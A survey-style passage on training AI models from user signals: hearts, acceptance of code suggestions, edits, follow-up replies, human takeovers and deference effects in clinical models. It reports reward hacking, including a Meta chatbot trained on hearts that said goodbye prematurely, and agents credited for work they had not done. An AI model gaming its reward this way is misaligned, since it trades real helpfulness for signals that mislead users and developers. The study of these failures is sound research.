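On later conversations, the classifier gave a message with a heart a higher score than one without 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions. With only ten models, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. But none of the ten had been trained on the heart score, and the classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

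### What training on hearts did

Meta then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Besides the heart classifier, Meta used a helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, and a safety reward model, trained on annotators' judgments of harmful responses. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied. At each step the model wrote four responses to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the best score. Each version then received at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

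| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The average heart scores of the two heart-trained versions had risen by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live rates had. The statistical ranges around the live increases (roughly 1% to 19%, and 19% to 37%) include these predicted increases, so the test can't show whether the classifier had begun to overestimate the gains.

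Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Safety violations rose by a similar amount in both versions.

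The clearest fault was that the chatbot began saying goodbye before users had finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often press it as they leave, and the classifier learned this association. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one added lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. The version with the 28% gain received 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses, and about 2,080 more of those responses contained "bye".

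Han and colleagues read conversations from the moderate version, saw no reward hacking, and considered it a good balance. Yet the share of its responses containing "bye" had almost tripled. Someone who only reads samples could easily miss a habit that appears in one response in fifty.

Models often game a reward by writing longer responses, but here response length barely changed. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A company that wants a warmer companion might be satisfied with these changes, but they are little evidence that the answers got better.

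### Adding user signals to other rewards

Combining rewards to prevent this kind of damage can fail, because a gain in one reward can offset a loss in another when they are added together. Suppose one reply to a cooking question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for hearts, and another scores 0.8 and 1.0 (invented scores on a common scale). With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.66. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.3, the second wins by 0.86 to 0.70, despite being less helpful.

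Meta's setup offered even weaker protection. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't grade responses to the everyday chats, where the heart score determined the winner. Han and colleagues suggest that in future, hearts should count only when a response already has a high helpfulness score. In the cooking example, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.9 would rule out the second reply regardless of the weight on hearts.

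The same weakness allowed the classifier's bias against proper refusals. Meta used a small safety classifier to filter out the examples that taught this bias, but the filtering barely helped. It then relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias, and violations still rose slightly. Meta's later *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) keeps models of user signals out of direct optimization and uses them only to help rank candidate responses.

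### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

Heart reactions are rare, but most conversations with more than one turn contain a user reply that might show what the user thought of the previous answer. Peng and colleagues used such replies from the WildChat log to train WildReward, a reward model, without any preference pairs. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted each reply into one of five levels, from rejection to clear satisfaction, and the researchers discarded the neutral ones. In a first sample of 10,000 replies, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

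To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted interested follow-up questions as mild approval. They also relabelled a neutral reply as positive if the user had shown approval within two turns while discussing the same thing, which increased the positive examples by 29%. They had 186,000 labelled responses in total.

WildReward treats the four remaining ordered levels as three yes-or-no questions about whether the response is better than level 1, level 2 and level 3. The reward is one plus the sum of the model's three probabilities of "yes". If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 2.7. This keeps the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

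Peng and colleagues compared the version with 8 billion parameters with eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
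| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward did best on factual correctness and on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a correct answer competes with a wrong one that looks better. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Oddly, though, a model trained on users' reactions was only middling at predicting which answers people prefer. This may be partly because gpt-oss-120b was told that when a user's message was unclear, it could label the example by its own judgment of the response's quality. Some of the labels are therefore a large language model's opinion, and it is unclear how many.

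Correcting a small number of labels about refusals had a large effect. Users often react angrily when a model correctly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and correct their labels. It corrected about 572, or 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised the rate at which the smaller version of WildReward ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections thus made the model more likely to favor refusals of every kind, including wrong ones, although the average of the two figures improved.

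WildReward worked fairly well as a source of rewards. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts during training and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when one of the conventional reward models scored the answers. The average reached only 58.6 when the model wrote all its answers before training began. This is consistent with the case for on-policy data, but the model also wrote only four answers per prompt in that version, so there were fewer to choose from.

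Benchmarks like these give little information about what happens when a model keeps learning from its own users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated this with very small models that worked on shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. Its first version learned mostly from the WildReward labels and did well on held-out examples, but it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with more than 90% confidence.

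A second version was trained on a larger model's labels, and it also counted users politely giving up as successes. Three of five simulated runs collapsed after training on such errors on the first night. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks, after which they slowly got worse, perhaps because so few examples passed the check.

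Kongsilp also ran a customer service benchmark in which the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the accepted attempts were still failures, because customers had thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. The experiments used simulated people and tiny models, so the exact figures may not carry over to real users and larger models. The problem in the customer service benchmark would remain, however, because a judge can't learn an outcome from a customer's reaction if the customer doesn't know it.

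### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Programmers who use autocomplete do see what they are accepting. In a post that Cursor published in September 2025, Jackson and colleagues explain how they train on these choices. The model can show a suggestion or show nothing. As an illustration, they give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

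$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At 10% it loses 0.15, so the model does better not to show it. The threshold equals the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty, so a developer can change it by adjusting those values. A reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4, for instance, set it at 40%.

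The on-policy average behind each of Cursor's updates is called the policy gradient. With $\theta$ for the weights and $J$ for the average reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's action and $R$ is the reward. Training makes accepted suggestions more probable in similar code and rejected ones less probable. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it causes no change by itself. The model still learns restraint, because lowering the probability of a rejected suggestion raises the probability of the alternatives, including showing nothing.

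The simple version of this reward can favour short, easy suggestions over more useful ones. A closing bracket that programmers accept 90% of the time earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function that they accept 35% of the time earns 0.10, though the function saves far more work. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original system for its coding assistant, Copilot, aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can also favour lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then made its suggestions too long by padding them with comments.

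Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if programmers accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and have about 21 fewer unwanted interruptions. This is an improvement for people trying to concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at writing code.

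A company can also get fewer and better-received suggestions without training the model, by adding a small filter that hides the ones the user will probably reject. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports A/B tests at the software company JetBrains in which a filter raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but reduced the share of code that programmers completed with the tool. Jackson and colleagues preferred to train the model itself because it already captures much more about the code than a small filter could.

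The label is also crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's method, records a rejection whenever the user edits something else or takes more than ten seconds to press Tab. Each request also produces only one suggestion and one reaction, which rules out GRPO, a popular training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. RLinf did not have enough real users for its experiment, so it used a language model to grade the suggestions. The gains therefore show only that the training code works.

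### Using acceptance to tune a grader

GitHub deliberately uses a language model as a grader in training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that writes eight responses for the same moment in an editing session, more than a programmer would want to review. The grader passes or fails each one, and the update favours responses that beat the average of the eight. Rules can also fail a response regardless of its grade, for example if the code compiled before the edit but doesn't afterwards.

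Users still have an indirect influence. GitHub ran the grader on recorded editing sessions in which programmers had accepted or dismissed a suggestion, and compared its verdicts with the programmers' decisions. A coding agent then studied the disagreements and rewrote the grader's instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. These gains are small, and GitHub measured them on the same sessions that guided the rewriting.

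It is unclear whether training directly on acceptance works better than training with a grader. In November 2025 GitHub released a model for suggesting edits that was trained with a grader. It showed suggestions 24.5% less often than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate. Multiplying these as before shows that accepted suggestions fell by about 4%. Cursor's results were very similar, but the products and their starting points differ too much for a fair comparison. A grader can provide reasons why a suggestion is bad and can evaluate suggestions that no user ever saw, but its judgements can also differ from what programmers want in ways that only their behaviour would reveal.

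Acceptance and dismissal depend on the editor as well as the model. When GitHub's editor stopped repeating suggestions that the programmer had ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, with no change to the model's weights. A developer who trained on the earlier dismissals would have penalized the model for the editor's repetition.

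## Training on corrections, follow-up messages and overrides

A user who rewrites a sentence, writes back to complain or takes over the controls gives the developer more information than one who clicks a thumbs-down, because the response shows where the model went wrong and often what it should have done instead. If someone deletes one paragraph of a five-paragraph email, for example, the developer knows which paragraph was the problem. The other four are harder to interpret, because the user may have liked them or may have stopped editing once the email was good enough.

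### Edits as targets, pairs and costs

Each record in an editing log contains the user's request, the model's draft and the user's edited version. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues compare three ways to train on such records in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Supervised fine-tuning uses the edited version as the target. DPO uses it as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. Reinforcement learning trains the model to keep a penalty for the amount of editing low. If a user changes 30 words of a 100-word email, the penalty is 0.3.

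The three methods treat an unedited draft differently. Supervised fine-tuning uses it as a target, so the model learns to imitate itself. In DPO the two responses are identical, so the loss stays at 0.693 whatever the weights are, and the model learns nothing from the pair. A method that penalizes edits gives the draft a penalty of zero, the best possible score. But the user may have fixed the draft later in another program, or never sent it.

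Small edits cause a related problem. If a user changes one word in a 200-word email, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of all 200 words, including any bad ones the user didn't bother to fix. With DPO, only the changed word and the text after it affect the loss, because the words before the edit have the same probability in both versions and cancel out.

Misra and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal response in one edit. Under their assumptions about users, the gap between the edited versions and ideal responses is at most $1-\gamma$ times the gap for the original drafts. At most 20% of the gap remains if $\gamma$ is 0.8, but if it is 0.05, up to 95% may remain, and collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't help a model that imitates them. Their guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on $\gamma$, but it requires the log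 to cover a wide enough range of responses.

They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B as the writing assistant and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the simulated user. The user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, which varied with the type of article. In one set of logs, the user fixed every violation of these preferences, and in the other it fixed only some of them each time. The table shows the average editing cost on 200 new requests, where the user always made full edits. The cost can exceed 1 because a user can add more words than the draft contained.

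| Training method | Summaries, full edits in log | Summaries, partial edits in log | Emails, full edits in log | Emails, partial edits in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching among the three models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

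For summaries, supervised fine-tuning on partial edits had almost no benefit. DPO did better with partial edits, but with full edits it made summaries worse than no training. This was partly because models trained with DPO or the combined loss repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and the researchers had to trim the repetition from the outputs. The last row shows a program that tries all three trained models on new requests and gradually favors the one whose drafts need the least editing. It never came first, but its worst result was slightly closer to the best available than the combined loss's worst result was. The researchers didn't test using reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing directly.

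These experiments don't cover mistaken edits, because the simulated user's preferences defined what was right. The theory has the same limitation, because its ideal model is essentially the one whose drafts people edit least. If users keep changing a correct "its" to "it's", the ideal model writes "it's".

Other edits are correct but make poor general training data. If a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because the meeting has moved, the model had no access to that information, so training on the edit teaches it to guess. If a user replaces "Kind regards" with "Cheers, Dana", the edit is useful only for Dana. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), which supplied the two writing tasks, presents a method for personal edits that infers a description of the user's preferences and adds it to the prompt, because fine-tuning a separate model for every user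 would be expensive.

### Learning from the next message

Most chat users reply to the model's answer instead of editing it. Turning a reply into a training example usually requires a second answer and a judge to compare it with the first, and many complaints lose their value in that process. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening and colleagues use neither a second answer nor a judge. Their method, self-distillation, relies on the model's frequent ability to identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply.

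For example, a user might write, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

1. The model calculates how probable each token of its answer was, given the conversation up to the question.
2. The developer adds the complaint to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in the old one.
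3. A program compares the two probabilities for each token.
4. An update makes a token more probable if the complaint raised its probability, and less probable if the complaint lowered it.

The comparison in the third step is a log-ratio, called the token's advantage:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $i$ of its answer before it read the complaint, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives to the same token afterwards. Both take the earlier tokens of the answer as given. With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might look like this:

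| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have ended there. After the comma, more words are likely even when the model has read the complaint, so "water" is penalized very little. A thumbs-down would apply to the correct "YES" as well as to the rest. During the update the model sees only the original question, so it has to learn to stop after "YES" without seeing the complaint.

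Distillation normally means training one model to match the probabilities of a stronger one. Here the teacher is the model with the complaint in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The teacher stays fixed during each update, and minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two gives the same change in weights, on average, as using the log-ratios.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat log selected for signs of feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 user replies. Each cell in the table below gives the score before and after training.

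| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

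AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge, while IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Most of the changes are small. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points equals five or six prompts. Qwen3-4B had both the clearest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the clearest loss, 1.2 points on Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models are worse at using the user's reply. That may explain the loss, but it is hard to reconcile with the same model having the largest gain.

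When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers. Selecting the conversations did help. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, and it lost 0.6 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. The improvement may also depend on details of the set-up, because the same model's IFEval score fell when Li and colleagues trained it on whole follow-up messages.

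Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer, and these have little effect on training even without a classifier to remove them. In one example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 × 4. Conditioning the model on the second request barely changed the probability of any word in the email, so the advantages were close to zero. But the method doesn't filter out personal preferences. When a user asked for a more formal version of a draft, words like "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages, and training on these would make a shared model more formal for everyone.

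The form of the reply matters too. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems, both from models or datasets rather than users. One was a complete correct solution, and the other was a critique that repeated the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Models trained with the critique answered correctly 35.8% of the time, against 30.6% with the complete solution. The exact gap is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and both figures come from the best point in training.

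The token advantages suggest why. The complete solution used different wording and a different method, so it lowered the probability of almost every token, even in answers that were entirely correct. A critique that only marked a step as correct without repeating it had a similar effect. If this also holds for user feedback, a user who pastes in their own rewrite may penalize good sentences along with bad ones. A lightly edited copy of the model's answer would then be better feedback for self-distillation, although it is a poor target for supervised fine-tuning.

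Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B as it chatted with a simulated user with fixed tastes. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Adapting this quickly is convenient if the model serves one person but risky if thousands share it, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish a well-meant reply from a hostile one.

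### Separating verdicts from instructions

A user who writes "You should have checked the file first" tells an AI agent both that it did badly and what to do differently. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on these two kinds of information separately, calling the verdict an evaluative signal and the instruction a directive signal. The system works with OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a person's own computer, and learns from error messages and test results as well as from what users write.

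After each action, a judge model scores the action +1, −1 or 0 based on what happened next. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. The judge also checks whether the user's reply or the error message contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" expresses approval but contains no correction, so it produces only a reward. If there is a correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The agent's model then rescores its earlier response with the hint in the prompt, much as in self-distillation, except that the hint replaces the user's raw message. The training loss is the sum of a loss for the reward and a loss for the hint.

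A bad hint can make training unstable by drastically changing the token probabilities. The system generates several hints and picks the one that best preserves the model's own likely next tokens. It also caps the size of each token's log-ratio. With the cap of 1 that the researchers used for personal agents, the comma's −2.48 in the example above would become −1.

Wang and colleagues measured how fast this works by having a language model play three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first response met the user's wishes three times in a row. They compared their method with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which store information about users outside the model's weights.

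| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, separate training for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints carry more information than verdicts, but they are rarer, which is probably why learning from hints alone was so slow. Adding hints to verdicts helped in both settings, though the quality of the hints mattered. In a test with a larger model, verdicts with randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, no better than the 15.8 for verdicts alone, while well-chosen hints reduced the number to about 12.5.

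When each user's model was trained separately, changing the weights was no faster than taking notes. It had an advantage only when the three users shared a model. Their wishes didn't conflict, so a student who wants plain prose and a colleague who wants numbered lists would be a harder test. The student's wish to hide the use of AI from a teacher also shows that a user can give clear, consistent feedback in favor of something other people would object to.

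### Learning from people who take the controls

Robotics researchers have long trained machines on human interventions because recorded demonstrations by skilled operators, who rarely get into trouble, rarely show how to get out of it. When a robot that imitates these demonstrations makes a small mistake, it soon ends up in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where it is likely to make another. A robot that goes wrong on 1% of steps in a 100-step task takes one bad step on average if it recovers each time, but about 37 if it never recovers.

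DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a 2011 method that addresses this. The robot acts, and an expert labels each situation it encounters with the action it should have taken. The developer adds these labels to the training data, retrains the robot and repeats the process. But people find it hard to name the right motor command at every moment without holding the controls. In a later variant, human-gated DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when necessary, and the robot learns from what the expert does during the takeover.

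In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence train a model of the same name on both such takeovers and the robot's own attempts. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robot first attempts a task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

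A second model, the value function, then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Its predictions show which actions helped. Let $\hat{n}_t$ be the predicted number of remaining steps at time $t$. The advantage of an action, measured over the next $N$ steps, is

$$A_t = \hat{n}_t - \big(N + \hat{n}_{t+N}\big).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps. If it predicts 85 after ten steps, the robot is five steps ahead of schedule, and the advantage is +5. If the robot has instead crumpled the shirt and the prediction has risen to 120, the advantage is −30.

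The developers label each action positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. They then train the robot to produce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is in use, they set the label to positive so that it produces the kind of action that went well. Actions from a human takeover always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues note that this is reasonable only if the experts' corrections are always good.

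On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For assembling boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the corrections, because the main experiments don't compare the same task with and without takeovers. The robot also improved in two tests without takeovers. On a simpler laundry task it improved by 50% over two rounds, and in another test it learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. The researchers think corrections mostly fix large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the task, and even experts correct inconsistently and can't do much about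 qualities like overall speed.

The operators were also experts, and customers who grab a robot's arm at home would probably give less reliable corrections. The company they worked with tests its robots between rounds, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the chance to test each new version as an advantage of training in batches. Software agents can be corrected without an expert. In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) use a second model to replace the first faulty step of a failed attempt, and the agent then continues by itself.

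### Why no override doesn't mean approval

Behavior that a person didn't override isn't necessarily correct, because people take time to react. Suppose a car's driving software starts drifting towards the edge of the lane, and the driver notices and takes the wheel three seconds later. Those three seconds are the worst driving in the log, so a developer who labels them as good because they contain no override is training the software to drift.

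People also let poor actions pass because stepping in takes effort. An operator who stops a robot from tearing a shirt may well let it fold the shirt slowly. Other people aren't watching, or trust the system too much to check it. The Physical Intelligence method avoids this problem for the robot's own actions, because it labels them using the value function and the outcome of the attempt. This works when there is an outcome to check, but for a drafted email or a medical recommendation, the person's decision may be the only evidence in the log.

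An override can also be wrong. A doctor may dismiss a drug alert because the patient has taken that combination safely for years, or because it is the twentieth alert of the shift, and the click is the same either way. Suppose that 60 of 100 dismissed alerts were unnecessary and 40 were useful warnings. A system that learned to hide every alert of the kind doctors dismiss would spare them 60 interruptions but also hide 40 useful warnings. Someone has to compare a sample of dismissals with the patients' records to find the real proportion.

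### When deference changes the data

In hospitals, failing to override a model's error can create evidence that the error was right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, by Challen and colleagues, warned in 2019 that a predicted prognosis may influence treatment in a way that makes the prediction come true. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors believe it, they may choose palliative care over treatment. If the patient then dies, the record appears to confirm the prediction.

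In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when developers retrain a model on records altered by its own predictions. They used data on 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients had died. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed that patient's record to a death with a probability that represented clinicians' trust in the model. The developers then used the altered records for the next update.

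With full trust, the effect is large from the start. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive. The simulated models began with a false positive rate of 20%, so they predicted death for 180 of the survivors. After one round of complete deference, the records contain 280 deaths. If a model also correctly flagged 80 of the original 100 deaths, only 80 of its 260 predictions of death (31%) were right, but all 260 count as correct in the new records.

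As updates continued under full trust, the false positive rate kept rising. The researchers reset the cutoff after every update to keep the rate at 20%, but they had to calculate it from records in which earlier false alarms counted as deaths. In one test, the AUC stayed stable despite the rise. This common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to one who survived. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but it predicted death for more and more of them.

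Developers normally retrain models to keep up with changes in patients and treatment. In the simulation without deference, yearly updates improved the model. But with full deference, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one retrained every year. Updating on only the newest data was among the worst ways to retrain, since it discarded the older records that the model hadn't affected.

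Clinicians who trusted the model less slowed the damage. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to halve the number of false records at the start. One was to raise the model's cutoff so that it made half as many false alarms, with clinicians following all of them. The other was to keep the cutoff and have clinicians catch half of the false alarms at random. Having clinicians catch them worked considerably better. A higher cutoff removes only borderline errors, while the simulated clinicians also caught high-confidence errors. Real clinicians probably don't catch errors at random, and may be least likely to catch the high-confidence ones.

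The 2022 experiments also tested whether software could find the false records afterwards. On a dataset for predicting income, three methods found randomly planted label errors better than chance, but had more trouble with errors that came from a model's own predictions. On a credit dataset, none of them did better than chance at finding the model's errors. This makes sense, because a record that a model has corrupted matches the model's predictions, so it doesn't stand out. Larger neural networks got worse faster than simple models when the false positive rate was 20%, since they could fit the false records more closely.

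Both papers report simulations, and the assumption that every trusted false alarm ends in a death is deliberately extreme. But the same mechanism applies outside medicine. If a translator trusts a model and leaves a wrong term in place, the term counts as correct in the editing log, and the next version of the model will be more likely to use it.

Good care can distort the records in the opposite direction. If a model correctly warns that a patient is getting worse, and treatment saves the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on many such cases may learn that these patients are at low risk and stop warning about them. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* analyses how replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to wrong risk estimates. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*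 also describes how such models' success may undermine them.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected records. Of the practical methods tested on the hospital data, discarding every new case in which the model had predicted death worked best in both sets of simulations. But this also discards the cases in which the model was right, leaving few new examples of the patients it is most important to identify. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) also suggests removing outcomes that the model may have influenced.

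A hospital could also collect better evidence about deference. Adam and colleagues propose asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see the model's prediction. Doing this for only a random sample of patients would avoid slowing down everyone's work. If a doctor expected a patient to survive but changed their mind after seeing the prediction, the model may have influenced the outcome, and the developers can leave that case out of the next update.

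## Random errors and unrepresentative samples in feedback

Even feedback that the model hasn't influenced can mislead training. Some users press the wrong button. Most users never give feedback, and those who do may differ from the rest. Careful users can also want opposite things, and training averages their preferences into a single target. Collecting more feedback makes up for wrong button presses, but not for an unrepresentative sample or disagreement between users.

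### What random mistakes cost

Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B, but each vote has a 20% chance of going to the wrong answer. A keeps 80% of the votes meant for it and picks up 20% of those meant for B, so its recorded share is 0.56 + 0.06 = 62%. For any true share $p$ and flip rate $\varepsilon$ (the chance that a vote goes to the wrong answer), the recorded share is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

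A still wins, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 12, a factor of $1-2\varepsilon = 0.6$. The chance variation in the votes hasn't shrunk, so a developer needs about $1/0.6^2 = 2.8$ times as many votes to measure the preference with the same precision. That multiple rises steeply with the flip rate, to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

Errors that all favor the same option, such as those from users who reward flattery, are worse than random errors. If 70% of users prefer A, but 30% of their votes go to B and none go the other way, A's share is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and B wins. A developer with a thousand votes might still suspect a tie, but with a million the wrong result looks certain.

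### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the DPO loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary loss on a preference pair as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The corrected loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

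To see why it works, let $A$ be the ordinary loss when the label is correct and $B$ the loss when it is flipped. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is

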